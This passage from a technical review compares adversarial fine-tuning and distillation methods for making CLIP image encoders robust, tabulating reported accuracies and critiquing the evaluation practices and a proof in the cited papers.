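Wang and colleagues compared ΔCLIP with TeCoA and FARE models, all fine-tuned from OpenAI's ViT-L/14. In the table, the fraction after each name is the budget used in fine-tuning. The COCO column measures how well the model finds the right caption for an image in COCO, a set of captioned photographs. The last column shows accuracy under attack at 4/255.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | COCO captions | ImageNet, robust |
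|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 75.5% | 70.8% | 68.9% | 56.4% | 0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.1% | 32.5% | 47.6% | 40.3% | 35.7% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.5% | 40.6% | 53.4% | 53.6% | 17.4% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 74.9% | 19.8% | 39.6% | 32.9% | 42.5% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.8% | 23.7% | 43.9% | 45.9% | 35.4% |

TeCoA at 4/255 makes CLIP more robust on ImageNet and lowers its clean accuracy there by only 0.6 points. But accuracy on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A falls by 51 points, and caption retrieval gets much worse. FARE does better on ImageNet-A and especially on caption retrieval, but is less robust on ImageNet.

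Nguyen and colleagues tested the same kinds of model on 13 datasets not used in fine-tuning. They report robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, on 1,000 images per dataset.

| Model | ImageNet, clean | Other 13, clean | ImageNet, robust | Other 13, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2% | 54.2% | 44.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4% | 61.1% | 33.3% | 32.4% |
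| CARE, 4/255 | 78.1% | 62.2% | 47.1% | 34.5% |

On the unseen datasets, FARE keeps seven points more clean accuracy than TeCoA and is about equally robust. Its half-point lead in robustness comes entirely from PCAM, a set of tissue images with two classes. FARE scores 50.0% on clean PCAM images and 50.2% on attacked ones, which is what a model would get by always giving the same answer. Without PCAM, both methods average 30.9% to 31.0% accuracy on attacked images.

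Nguyen and colleagues' method, CARE, trains one encoder with TeCoA's loss and another with FARE's. Extra loss terms keep the two encoders' outputs on clean images similar, and the final model is a running average of their weights. With ViT-L/14, CARE beats both TeCoA and FARE on all four averages but takes roughly twice the training compute. With the smaller ViT-B/32, it is less robust than TeCoA on ImageNet (25.4% against 28.6%) but more robust on the other datasets (25.6% against 23.0%).

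These results contradict the strict form of the third premise, because CLIP can become substantially robust on many unseen datasets without adversarial pre-training. Fu and colleagues are still right that fine-tuned models are much weaker than a model trained from scratch, such as ΔCLIP, especially on Stanford Cars.

### Is overfitting to ImageNet the cause?

Wang and colleagues suggest that quick fine-tuning on a dataset as small as ImageNet may cause overfitting and so damage the original model's ability to generalise. The results for TeCoA at 2/255 fit this explanation well, since its clean accuracy rises on ImageNet and falls on nearly all the other datasets.

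The models could be overfitting to the class names, the photographs, or both. Class names cannot explain the loss on ImageNet-A, because all 200 of its classes are also ImageNet classes. FARE uses no class names, yet it loses 47 points there, nearly as many as TeCoA. On Stanford Cars, by contrast, FARE loses 14 points and TeCoA loses 40, so the class names probably cause most of TeCoA's loss on fine distinctions that ImageNet lacks.

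Waseda and colleagues tested whether replacing labels with richer text helps. They had a vision-language model describe every ImageNet training image in about 50 words, and added a contrastive loss on these captions to FARE's loss. They call the method quality text-guided adversarial fine-tuning (QT-AFT).

Their motivation came from measuring what each attack changes. Clean images had an average cosine similarity of 0.285 to their label prompts and 0.313 to their captions. TeCoA's attack lowered these to 0.120 and 0.203, leaving much of the match with the caption intact. QT-AFT's attack lowered them to 0.171 and 0.091. Training against TeCoA's attack teaches an encoder less about protecting the parts of an image that the label does not mention.

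The table gives averages over 16 unseen datasets for a ViT-B/16, with AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Method | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 43.3% | 21.8% |
| FARE | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| FARE with a label loss | 49.7% | 23.3% |
| FARE with a caption loss (QT-AFT) | 51.6% | 25.8% |

Captions gave 2.5 points more robustness than labels. The advantage did not clearly hold for ViT-L/14. On 12 datasets, QT-AFT had 24.7% robust accuracy and FARE had 25.5%, although QT-AFT was 2.6 points better on clean images. PCAM again affects the ranking, because QT-AFT would be slightly more robust without it.

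Waseda and colleagues also removed some kinds of words from the captions to see which mattered. Removing adjectives and adverbs lowered robust accuracy from 25.8% to 24.3%, and they conclude that descriptive words help. But captions reduced to nouns, which also lack adjectives and adverbs, gave 25.6%. Differences of a point or so in this experiment are probably too small to interpret.

Generating the captions took about ten days on two A100s, or 48 times as many GPU-hours as fine-tuning the ViT-B/16. A smaller captioning model took three days on one GPU and gave almost the same result (25.5%). Each dataset needs to be captioned only once.

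*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also replaces ImageNet with web images. Its method, AdvFLYP, fine-tunes CLIP on one million image-text pairs from LAION-400M, slightly fewer images than ImageNet has. As in ΔCLIP's training, the attack perturbs a whole batch at once to raise the contrastive loss, but AdvFLYP starts from pre-trained CLIP weights. A regularised version also penalises differences in embeddings and match probabilities, both between clean and attacked images and between the fine-tuned model and the original CLIP.

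Xing and colleagues also ran the contrastive loss on ImageNet with ordinary label prompts, which separates the effect of the loss from the effect of the data. The table shows averages over 14 datasets for a ViT-B/32, with a weak budget of 1/255 for both training and testing.

| Loss | Fine-tuning data | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | none | 62.03% | 0.05% |
| TeCoA | ImageNet | 51.35% | 32.17% |
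| Contrastive | ImageNet with label prompts | 51.66% | 31.23% |
| Contrastive (AdvFLYP) | 1 million web pairs | 54.27% | 34.94% |
| AdvFLYP, regularised | 100,000 web pairs | 53.66% | 31.79% |
| AdvFLYP, regularised | 1 million web pairs | 55.84% | 37.74% |

The contrastive loss alone made almost no difference, while web data improved both clean and robust accuracy by about three points. Xing and colleagues also trained on ImageNet images captioned by a vision-language model. This beat the existing methods, but by a smaller margin than AdvFLYP did. Some of the benefit therefore comes from richer text and some from more varied images. Using ten times as much web data raised robustness by about six points, and robustness was still rising at one million pairs.

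This partly supports the overfitting account. TeCoA lowered the model's clean accuracy by 10.7 points and AdvFLYP lowered it by 7.8, so replacing ImageNet recovered roughly a quarter of the loss. The rest may result from making the model robust at all, or from training on a million pairs when the original CLIP had 400 million.

Results on the ImageNet variants show the same pattern. Xing and colleagues compared regularised AdvFLYP with PMG-AFT, a version of TeCoA that also keeps predictions close to the original CLIP's. Robust accuracy in this table is measured under PGD-10 at 1/255.

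| Dataset | CLIP, clean | PMG-AFT, clean | AdvFLYP, clean | PMG-AFT, robust | AdvFLYP, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.75% | 61.74% | 52.43% | 39.42% | 31.15% |
| ImageNet-R | 65.10% | 59.94% | 60.40% | 40.95% | 42.45% |
| ImageNet-A | 29.71% | 12.32% | 13.32% | 3.01% | 4.04% |
| ObjectNet | 33.28% | 21.47% | 22.36% | 9.61% | 10.72% |

PMG-AFT leads by eight points in robustness on ImageNet but trails slightly on the variants, as expected if its lead came from training on ImageNet's photographs. But AdvFLYP, which never trained on ImageNet, also loses more than half of CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-A, so most of that loss must have another cause. Training on web pairs did not help with satellite images either. On EuroSAT, AdvFLYP had 4.67% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 13.11% for TeCoA.

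The most common remedy in recent work is to keep the tuned model close to the original. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that FARE constrains the embeddings, PMG-AFT the predictions, and AdvFLYP both. In AdvFLYP, penalizing changes to the embeddings raised clean accuracy by 3.2 points and left robustness unchanged, while penalizing changes to the predictions raised robustness by 2.5 points and slightly lowered clean accuracy.

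Comparing these methods also requires a strong attack. In Xing and colleagues' tests, TGA-ZSR, another descendant of TeCoA, averaged 37.93% accuracy under PGD-10, well above TeCoA, but only 0.07% under AutoAttack. Its apparent robustness was almost certainly due to gradient masking. When Nguyen and colleagues retrained TGA-ZSR with their own settings, it performed like TeCoA, with 23.3% accuracy on unseen datasets under AutoAttack at 4/255, so the original training settings may have caused the problem.

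### Distilling from a fine-tuned teacher

A fine-tuned ViT-L/14 can serve as the robust teacher for distillation. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Confound from All Sides, Distill with Resilience*, used one fine-tuned with TeCoA to teach smaller CLIP models, including a ViT-B/32 and two ResNets. The students trained on ImageNet for ten epochs at a perturbation budget of 2/255, with their text encoders frozen.

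Dong and colleagues argue that the usual untargeted attacks, such as ordinary PGD, transfer too little of the teacher's zero-shot robustness. These attacks push an image away from its correct class by the easiest route, which for a photograph of a husky may nearly always lead to another breed of dog. The student then learns how the teacher behaves near the boundaries between similar ImageNet classes, but little about the rest of the space, where the classes of an unseen dataset may lie. A targeted attack pushes the image toward a chosen wrong class. Using many targets covers more of the space, but each attack is weaker.

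They tested this by distilling with each kind of attack. The figures for unseen data are averages over SUN397, Flowers102 and CIFAR-100, and robust accuracy is accuracy under PGD attack at 2/255.

| Attack during distillation | ImageNet, robust | Three unseen datasets, robust |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 29.13% | 16.87% |
| Targeted | 25.88% | 20.59% |
| Multi-objective | 36.58% | 24.74% |

A ViT-B/32 fine-tuned using TeCoA without a teacher averages 19.36% on the same three datasets, which is better than untargeted distillation from a robust teacher achieved.

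**The multi-objective attack.** Dong and colleagues' method, MOO-AD, makes ten adversarial examples for each image and tries to spread them across the wrong classes. It numbers the classes from 1 to C and defines two quantities from the student's probabilities:

$$F_1(x') = \sum_{c=1}^{C} c\,[p_S(x')]_c, \qquad F_2(x') = C - F_1(x')$$

F₁ is the average class number under the student's prediction. Lowering F₁ raises F₂ by the same amount, so no single image can minimise both. The attack settles the conflict differently for each example by giving it its own pair of weights, w₁ and w₂, which add up to one. It then minimises, apart from a tiny extra term,

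$$\max\left(w_1 F_1',\ w_2 F_2'\right)$$

where F₁′ and F₂′ are F₁ and F₂ minus the cross-entropies of the student and the teacher. Subtracting these rewards examples that fool both networks.

Ignoring the cross-entropies, the maximum is smallest when w₁F₁ = w₂F₂, which gives F₁ = w₂C. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 pull the average class number toward 200, and weights of 0.3 and 0.7 pull it toward 700. The first 398 ImageNet classes are animals and most of the others are objects, so the first pair of weights may move one copy of the husky toward another animal, and the second pair may move another copy toward a piece of equipment.

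The student could produce an average of 700 by predicting class 700 or by splitting its probability evenly between classes 400 and 1,000. Dong and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage over targeted attacks, because it can place examples where several decision boundaries meet. However, the class numbering is arbitrary, and a different order would give different attacks. The paper's formulas and pseudocode also differ in some signs, so the exact attack is uncertain.

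The distillation loss compares the two networks on the clean image and on each of the n attacked copies:

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(p_T(x)\,\|\,p_S(x)\right) + \frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}\left(p_T(x'_i)\,\|\,p_S(x'_i)\right)$$

As in AdaAD, the student learns to match the teacher's output on the same attacked image. Another loss term, group matching, compares the teacher's ten predictions with the student's ten as two sets, so that the student also learns to reproduce how much the predictions vary.

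**Gains.** The table shows ViT-B/32 averages over ImageNet and 14 other datasets at 2/255. The teacher averages 70.95% clean and 54.19% under PGD-20.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, no teacher | 48.83% | 27.33% | 25.75% |
| FARE | 56.68% | 30.94% | 29.30% |
| Distillation, untargeted attack | 55.48% | 32.37% | 31.06% |
| The same with group matching | 56.03% | 32.96% | 31.44% |
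| Distillation, multi-objective attack | 57.72% | 34.43% | 33.29% |
| The same with group matching (MOO-AD) | 58.96% | 35.70% | 34.16% |

MOO-AD beats TeCoA by 8.4 points under AutoAttack. Simple distillation with an untargeted attack accounts for 5.3 of those points, so the robust teacher contributes more than the new attack. PCAM inflates the overall gain somewhat. Without it, the gain under PGD-20 would fall from 8.4 points to 6.7.

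Untargeted distillation does much better on this average than on the three unseen datasets in the earlier test. If both tests used the same losses, the published figures imply that the multi-objective attack was only about 0.9 points ahead on the remaining 11 datasets. Dong and colleagues' explanation may hold for some datasets, but untargeted examples can transfer zero-shot robustness to others.

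The number of attacks per image may also explain part of the advantage. With one multi-objective example per image, the student's robust accuracy under PGD-20 was 32.17%, no better than with untargeted distillation, and each epoch took 55 minutes. Accuracy rose to 35.70% with ten examples (99 minutes per epoch) and 36.11% with thirty (182 minutes). Training on ten untargeted examples from different random starts would be a useful control, and it is unclear whether the untargeted results used that many. Mixing untargeted examples into MOO-AD's set lowered robust accuracy to 33.25%, which is surprising if the different kinds of attack complement each other.

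Dong and colleagues also prove that, under a certain condition, the robust error on the training set plus the new examples is an upper bound on the error on the original set. This is mostly because the added examples are harder than the originals. The result does not show that lowering the bound improves robustness on unseen datasets.

Students with other architectures gained less. AutoAttack accuracy was 24.58% for a ResNet-50, compared with 21.74% under TeCoA, and 28.30% for a ResNet-101, compared with 24.93% under TeCoA.

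For fields far from ImageNet, a developer can fine-tune on images from the field. Dong and colleagues applied TeCoA and MOO-AD to a CLIP model for chest X-rays and measured the area under the ROC curve. On the CheXpert dataset under PGD-20 at 1/255, the area was 0.685 with TeCoA and 0.715 with MOO-AD. On PadChest, which includes rare conditions, it was only 0.483 and 0.527, close to chance.

### Combining a robust and an ordinary teacher

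A student distilled from a TeCoA-style teacher inherits the teacher's loss of clean accuracy along with its robustness. *MMT-ARD* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds the original CLIP ViT-L/14 as a second teacher. The student learns to match the original CLIP on clean images and, on attacked images, a teacher tuned with PMG-AFT.

A weight for each image decides how much each teacher counts. It depends on the ratio ρ of the teachers' confidences, where confidence is the highest class probability:

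$$w_{\mathrm{adv}}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda(\rho(x) - \tau)}}, \qquad w_{\mathrm{clean}}(x) = 1 - w_{\mathrm{adv}}(x)$$

λ sets how sharply the weight changes, and τ shifts the balance point. Suppose λ = 5, τ = 0.5, and the original CLIP has a confidence of 0.9 on the clean image. The robust teacher's weight is then 0.70 if its confidence on the attacked image is 0.6, and 0.20 if its confidence is 0.2.

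SAAD uses the opposite rule, giving more weight to images on which a robust teacher is uncertain, because very confident labels cause overfitting. Both rules could be right, since they were tested on very different models and datasets, but a teacher's confidence is not a reliable measure of its usefulness in general.

Li, Dong and colleagues report that the robust accuracy of a ViT-B/32 student on ImageNet at 1/255 rose by 4.32 points, from 45.02% to 49.34%. But their results table lists 49.00% for the student with only the robust teacher, so adding the second teacher gained only 0.34 points. At 4/255, the student with two teachers was slightly less robust (12.92% against 13.76%). Its clean accuracy rose from 61.84% to 63.48%, so the second teacher mainly helped on clean images. A ResNet-101 student benefited more, with robust accuracy at 1/255 rising from 20.44% to 27.30%.

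They also tried fixed weights, with robust accuracy measured at 2/255.

| Weights, robust to ordinary teacher | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Robust teacher only | 61.96% | 34.56% |
| 7 to 0.3 | 62.88% | 34.60% |
| 3 to 0.5 | 63.88% | 34.42% |
| 3 to 1 | 69.88% | 18.76% |
| 0.5 to 0.5 | 72.14% | 11.54% |
| Weights based on confidence | 63.48% | 34.78% |

A fixed ratio of 3 to 0.5 works about as well as the confidence rule, so a suitable overall balance seems to matter more than a separate weight for each image. The balance has to favour the robust teacher heavily, because with equal weights the student gained ten points of clean accuracy but lost two thirds of its robustness.

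## Using an ordinary CLIP as the teacher

Fu and colleagues' first premise is that a student can gain robustness only from a robust teacher. FARE casts doubt on this, because its student copies the original CLIP's embeddings and still becomes robust. Other methods similarly use an ordinary CLIP's class probabilities. Fu and colleagues propose one of these methods themselves, but they keep the premise by arguing that an ordinary CLIP is robust in a special sense.

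### PMG-AFT

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, observed that adversarial fine-tuning moves CLIP's weights further from their original values than ordinary fine-tuning does. Their method, PMG-AFT, adds two terms to TeCoA's loss to limit the damage:

$$\mathrm{CE}(S(x'), y) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\left(S(x')\,\|\,T(x')\right) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(S(x')\,\|\,S(x)\right)$$

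S is the student, T is the original CLIP with frozen weights, and x′ is an image attacked to fool S. The second term keeps the student's predictions on attacked images close to the original CLIP's on the same images. The third term, as in TRADES, makes the student's predictions on attacked and clean images agree.

The student and teacher start with the same weights, so the first attacks on the student fool the teacher equally well. The second term then rewards the student for keeping the mistakes it shares with the teacher, while the label term penalizes them. As training changes the student, attacks on it presumably affect the teacher less.

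Wang, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 on TinyImageNet and tested it on TinyImageNet and 15 other datasets. The table shows averages, with robust accuracy measured under PGD-10 at 1/255.

| Loss | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Label term only (TeCoA) | 46.99% | 26.96% |
| With the original CLIP as teacher | 58.28% | 28.44% |
| With both added terms (PMG-AFT) | 55.72% | 32.04% |

The teacher raised clean accuracy by 11 points but robustness by only 1.5. Most of the gain in robustness came with the TRADES-like term, which involves no teacher. The ablation has no row for that term alone, so the term might still need the teacher to work well.

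### Clean predictions as the target

A teacher that sees only clean images does not have to withstand the attack at all. Naghavian and Tavassolipour (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting*, add this term to the label loss:

$$\left(1 - [S(x')]_y\right)\,\mathrm{KL}\left(S(x')\,\|\,T(x)\right)$$

The factor in front gives more weight to images on which the attack succeeds. The weight is 0.1 if the student still gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 under attack, and 0.8 if that probability falls to 0.2. A further term keeps the student's embedding of the attacked image close to the original CLIP's.

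The student's distribution comes first in the KL divergence, whereas ARD puts the teacher's first. Naghavian and Tavassolipour argue that this order penalises the student more for giving a high probability to a class that the teacher gives a very low probability. Suppose the teacher gives three classes probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and the student gives them 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. The divergence is 1.57 with the student first and 0.62 with the teacher first.

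*AGFT* (2026) removes the correct labels and trains the student on the original CLIP's predictions, softened by a temperature. All the supervision then comes from a model with almost no robustness.

*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* compares several of these methods on a ViT-B/32 fine-tuned on ImageNet. The robust accuracies below are averages over 16 datasets, for perturbations of up to 2/255 from two of AutoAttack's attacks, each run for 20 steps.

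| Method | What the original image encoder supplies | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | nothing | 49.20% | 26.33% |
| FARE | embeddings | 57.09% | 29.34% |
| PMG-AFT | predictions on attacked images | 54.08% | 31.99% |
| AGFT | predictions, in place of labels | 56.35% | 33.60% |
| Labels with prediction matching | predictions on clean images | 54.81% | 34.91% |
| Labels with embedding matching | embeddings of clean images | 58.69% | 34.44% |

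The first four methods each use their own training settings, so some of the differences between them may not come from the teacher. The last two share the same settings and differ only in what the student has to match. Matching embeddings preserved about four points more clean accuracy but gave half a point less robustness.

A short derivation in the same paper explains the difference in clean accuracy. Let Δr be the change in the normalised image embedding, ψᵢ the text vector of class i, and pᵢ the original CLIP's probability for that class. For small changes, the loss from matching predictions is approximately

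$$\frac{1}{4\tau^2}\sum_{i,j} p_i\,p_j\left((\psi_i - \psi_j)\cdot\Delta r\right)^2$$

This loss penalises a change in the student's embedding only if it alters the image's similarity to one class relative to another, and the penalty is proportional to the product of the two classes' probabilities. That product is 0.25 if the teacher gives the classes 0.5 each, but 0.0099 if it gives them 0.99 and 0.01, which makes the penalty about 25 times weaker. A confident teacher therefore constrains the student's embedding only weakly, which may be why AGFT softens the predictions. Matching embeddings instead penalises changes in all directions equally, including many that don't affect the image's similarity to any text.

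The paper's proposed method, TRAG, lies between the two. It penalises changes most in the directions a text vector moves when the text input changes slightly. It reached 59.60% clean and 35.09% robust accuracy, so the exact form of guidance makes little difference to robustness. Weighting the guidance more heavily raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness.

An ordinary teacher also adds little training time. On two RTX 3090 cards, an epoch on ImageNet took 24.5 minutes with TeCoA, 27.4 with AGFT and 36.9 with PMG-AFT.

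### Adversarial Prompt Distillation

In *Adversarial Prompt Distillation for Vision-Language Models*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2024) leave CLIP's weights unchanged and train only prompts, which are short sequences of learnable vectors inserted into 12 layers of each encoder. They train separate prompts for each dataset, using 16 labelled images per class, so the results are not zero-shot.

The student and the teacher start as identical ordinary CLIPs. The student sees attacked images and learns to match the teacher's predictions on the clean versions. The teacher trains its own prompts at the same time, on clean images only, with the loss

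$$\mathrm{CE}(T(x), y) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(T(x), S(x')\right)$$

The second term moves the teacher's predictions toward those the student currently makes under attack, so the student can match them more easily. Robustness was highest at β = 0.2. Above 0.4, the teacher became too inaccurate on clean images, and the student lost both clean and robust accuracy.

The table gives averages over 11 datasets for a ViT-B/16, with PGD-100 at 1/255.

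| Prompts | Teacher | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder only | none | 74.42% | 3.86% |
| Image encoder only | none | 73.62% | 39.72% |
| Both encoders | none | 70.98% | 43.78% |
| Both encoders | ordinary CLIP | 75.73% | 48.38% |

The teacher added 4.6 points of robustness and 4.8 points of clean accuracy. Luo and colleagues also tried a teacher that they tuned on clean images and then froze. Its students still beat the methods without a teacher, though not the version in which both models train together. Under AutoAttack, the full method beat FAP-VL, the strongest competing method, by 3.42 points.

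Their results for the larger ViT-L/14 look better but are less reliable. Under PGD-100, the full method reached 73.53%, but prompts in the text encoder alone reached 38.03%, even though they leave the image encoder undefended. The attack probably missed many adversarial examples on this model, and Luo and colleagues ran AutoAttack only on the ViT-B/16.

### Proxy robustness

Fu and colleagues base their method on how CLIP models of different architectures respond to each other's adversarial examples. They took four ordinary CLIPs (ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101), attacked each with PGD-10 at 1/255, and tested the other three on the attacked images. On several of the eight datasets, ViT-B/32 lost no more than 20% of its performance on images made to fool the others. The vision transformers were much more robust to these images than the ResNets.

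The paper calls this ability proxy adversarial robustness. At the larger attack budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, the other CLIPs still kept at least 75% of their clean accuracy on images attacked to fool ViT-B/32. ALIGN, a vision-language model from outside the CLIP family, lost at most four points of accuracy on any of seven datasets.

Researchers ordinarily call the same observation a failed transfer attack, which is poor evidence of robustness. An attacker who can compute the teacher's gradients still defeats it easily. The TRAG paper reports that a direct attack at 2/255 on the ordinary ViT-B/16, which Fu and colleagues use as their main teacher, lowered caption retrieval on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, from 82.60% to 0.30%. Ordinary PGD is also not designed to transfer. Proxy robustness might be much lower against SGA, SA-Attack and OT-Attack, which Luo and colleagues list as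 attacks designed to transfer between vision-language models.

Proxy robustness could still be useful in training. When attacks on the student rarely fool the teacher, the teacher can give correct labels for the attacked images, even if it would not withstand attacks aimed at it directly.

The cause is unknown. Fu and colleagues found no similar effect among conventional classifiers. Images attacked to fool a ResNet-20 reduced the accuracy of six other networks from between 84% and 93% to between 6% and 15%. Fu and colleagues conjecture that training an image encoder and a text encoder together allows models to differ more. But they give no perturbation budget for the conventional networks, so the comparison with CLIP may not be fair.

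They also propose choosing a teacher by its clean accuracy, on the grounds that models with better clean accuracy have stronger proxy robustness. This follows almost automatically if an attack barely transfers, because a model's accuracy on the attacked images is then close to its clean accuracy, and the two measures rank models in almost the same order.

### How HPT-GPD trains the student

The full name of Fu and colleagues' method is heterogeneous proxy transfer with generalization-pivot decoupling. "Heterogeneous" refers to the teacher's different architecture. In the main experiments, an ordinary ViT-B/16 teaches a ViT-B/32 on TinyImageNet, and PGD-2 attacks the student during training. With S for the student and T for the teacher, the transfer loss is

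$$\mathrm{KL}\left(S(x')\,\|\,T(x')\right)$$

The student matches the teacher's prediction on the attacked image, as in PMG-AFT. But this teacher has a different architecture from the student, so the attack is less likely to fool the teacher, even at the start of training.

Training with this loss alone made the student more robust but less accurate on other datasets. Clean accuracy on Food101, a set of food photographs, fell from 75% to 61%. Fu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on TinyImageNet and split training into two stages to prevent it.

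**The warm-up.** The first stage uses a very low learning rate of 0.00005 and the teacher's predictions on clean images:

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(S(x')\,\|\,T(x)\right)$$

After each epoch, the program updates a running average of the weights, which starts at the original CLIP weights. The new average is 90% of its previous value plus 10% of the current student's weights. After five epochs, the original weights would still make up 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the average.

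The second stage starts again from the original CLIP and uses the transfer loss with a learning rate of 0.05, a thousand times higher than in the first stage. At the start of every later epoch, the program moves the student's weights to the midpoint between their current values and their warm-up average.

Each averaging halves the student's distance from the warm-up model. Suppose training starts at the warm-up model and every epoch moves the weights a distance d in the same direction. The distance at the end of each epoch, before averaging, is then d, 1.5d, 1.75d and so on, and stays below 2d. Without averaging, it would be 10d after ten epochs.

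The ablation shows the effect of the two stages, with robust accuracy under PGD-10 at 1/255.

| Training | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| PMG-AFT | 55.18% | 29.95% |
| Transfer loss | 52.31% | 38.06% |
| Transfer loss with warm-up (HPT-GPD) | 57.75% | 35.16% |

The warm-up raised clean accuracy by 5.4 points and lowered robustness by 2.9 points. It is unclear how much of this comes from the warm-up loss and how much from averaging the weights, since any model that stays closer to the original CLIP would probably keep more of its clean accuracy.

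The method also worked with other pairs of models. With a ViT-B/32 teacher, a ResNet-50 student did better than TeCoA on most datasets. At larger perturbation budgets, Fu and colleagues report PGD-10 robust accuracy of 17.76% for HPT-GPD and 7.89% for TeCoA at 4/255, and 5.73% and 1.35% at 8/255.

### The results under stronger attacks

The table shows Fu and colleagues' main results at 1/255, averaged over TinyImageNet and the 15 other datasets. For "AutoAttack, two attacks", they used only AutoAttack's two PGD variants. The times are for one RTX 3090.

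| Model | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack, two attacks | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 59.88% | 17.38% | 1.74% | – |
| TeCoA | 46.99% | 26.96% | – | 1,112 |
| PMG-AFT | 55.18% | 29.95% | 5.58% | 1,817 |
| HPT-GPD | 57.75% | 35.16% | 11.43% | 1,486 |

Training HPT-GPD for ten epochs takes about four hours.

HPT-GPD loses more than two thirds of its robust accuracy when the attack changes from PGD-10 to the AutoAttack variants. Gradient masking could cause such a drop, but a weak version of PGD-10 is the more likely cause. An ordinary CLIP, which has no defence, kept 17.38% accuracy under this attack, while Xing and colleagues measured 3.06% for the same type of model under their own PGD-10 on a similar set of datasets.

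The problem is clearest on PCAM, a dataset of tissue images. Fu and colleagues report that an ordinary CLIP classified 53.52% of the clean images correctly and 51.61% under PGD-10. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need* (2024) reports 0.11% for an ordinary CLIP under PGD-100. HPT-GPD's accuracy on PCAM was 58.15% under PGD-10, slightly higher than on clean images, but 0.87% under the AutoAttack variants.

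The AutoAttack results are therefore the ones to trust, and they make the ranking of the methods uncertain. Fu and colleagues leave TeCoA out of their AutoAttack comparison, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues had tested it on the same 16 datasets and found an average accuracy of 10.33%, only 1.1 points below HPT-GPD. TeCoA was ahead on ten of the datasets. HPT-GPD's higher average comes mainly from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, which contain similar everyday objects. On TinyImageNet, the training dataset, HPT-GPD's accuracy was only 2.32%, compared with 16.99% for TeCoA.

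The result for PMG-AFT is even harder to interpret, because other papers report much higher figures.

| Reported by | Fine-tuning data | Budget | TeCoA | PMG-AFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | TinyImageNet | 1/255 | – | 5.58% |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 10.33% | 17.91% |
| *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need* | TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 26.55% | 30.78% |
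| Xing and colleagues | ImageNet | 1/255 | 32.17% | 33.89% |
| TRAG | ImageNet | 2/255 | 26.33% | 31.99% |

The first three rows use the same model, fine-tuning data, budget and 16 test datasets, but their figures for PMG-AFT range from 5.58% to 30.78%. This spread is several times larger than HPT-GPD's advantage in any test. Different learning rates or attack implementations may explain it. PMG-AFT beats TeCoA in every row that includes both, so the evidence that an ordinary CLIP helps is fairly consistent. Showing that HPT-GPD is better than the other methods would require testing them all with the same code.

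Even the PGD-10 results are not fully comparable. Fu and colleagues say they trained and tested every baseline with the same settings, but their accuracies for TeCoA match those published by Wang, Zhang and colleagues to two decimal places on all 16 datasets. They evidently did retrain PMG-AFT, and got 29.95%, whereas the original paper reports 31.95%. Using the published figure reduces HPT-GPD's lead over PMG-AFT under PGD-10 from 5.2 points to 3.2.

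### The "adaptive" attack

An attacker might also exploit the teacher model that a defence relies on, so Fu and colleagues tested an attack that uses gradients from both the student and the teacher. HPT-GPD had 42.48% accuracy under this attack, which they present as evidence of robustness against adaptive attacks.

But the student had only 35.16% accuracy when PGD-10 attacked it alone, so the combined attack is the weaker test. The deployed system contains only the student, so an attacker who also tries to fool the teacher uses part of a limited perturbation on a network that doesn't affect the prediction. A strong white-box attack on the student, such as AutoAttack, already uses everything an attacker could exploit in this defence.

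The teacher's gradients would matter if both models ran together after training. Fu and colleagues also tried running an ordinary ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 together, and the pair had 18.07% robust accuracy, hardly more than the 17.38% of a single ordinary CLIP. Proxy robustness evidently gives little protection in deployment unless the student is adversarially trained.

### The proof

Fu and colleagues support the warm-up loss with a theorem. It bounds the student's total error on clean and attacked images by the sum of three quantities: how far the student's predictions on attacked images are from the teacher's on clean images, how far apart the two models are on clean images, and twice the teacher's error on clean images.

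The proof assumes that the loss obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the loss between two distributions is at most the sum of the losses from the first to any third distribution and from that one to the second. KL divergence does not obey this inequality, although Fu and colleagues state that convex losses such as cross-entropy and KL divergence do. For example, if three coins have heads probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, the divergence of the first from the third is 0.511. The divergence of the first from the second is 0.144 and that of the second from the third is 0.092, which add up to only 0.236.

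If a student misclassifies an attacked image, either it disagrees with the teacher about that image or the teacher is also wrong. The student's error rate is therefore at most the rate of disagreement plus the teacher's error rate on the same images. For example, if the two models disagree on 20% of the attacked images and the teacher misclassifies 30% of them, the student misclassifies at most 50%.

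Proxy robustness keeps the teacher's error rate in this sum low, and the transfer loss reduces the disagreement. However, the bound applies only to the images used to measure both rates. A new attack on the finished student may produce images on which the models disagree far more often.

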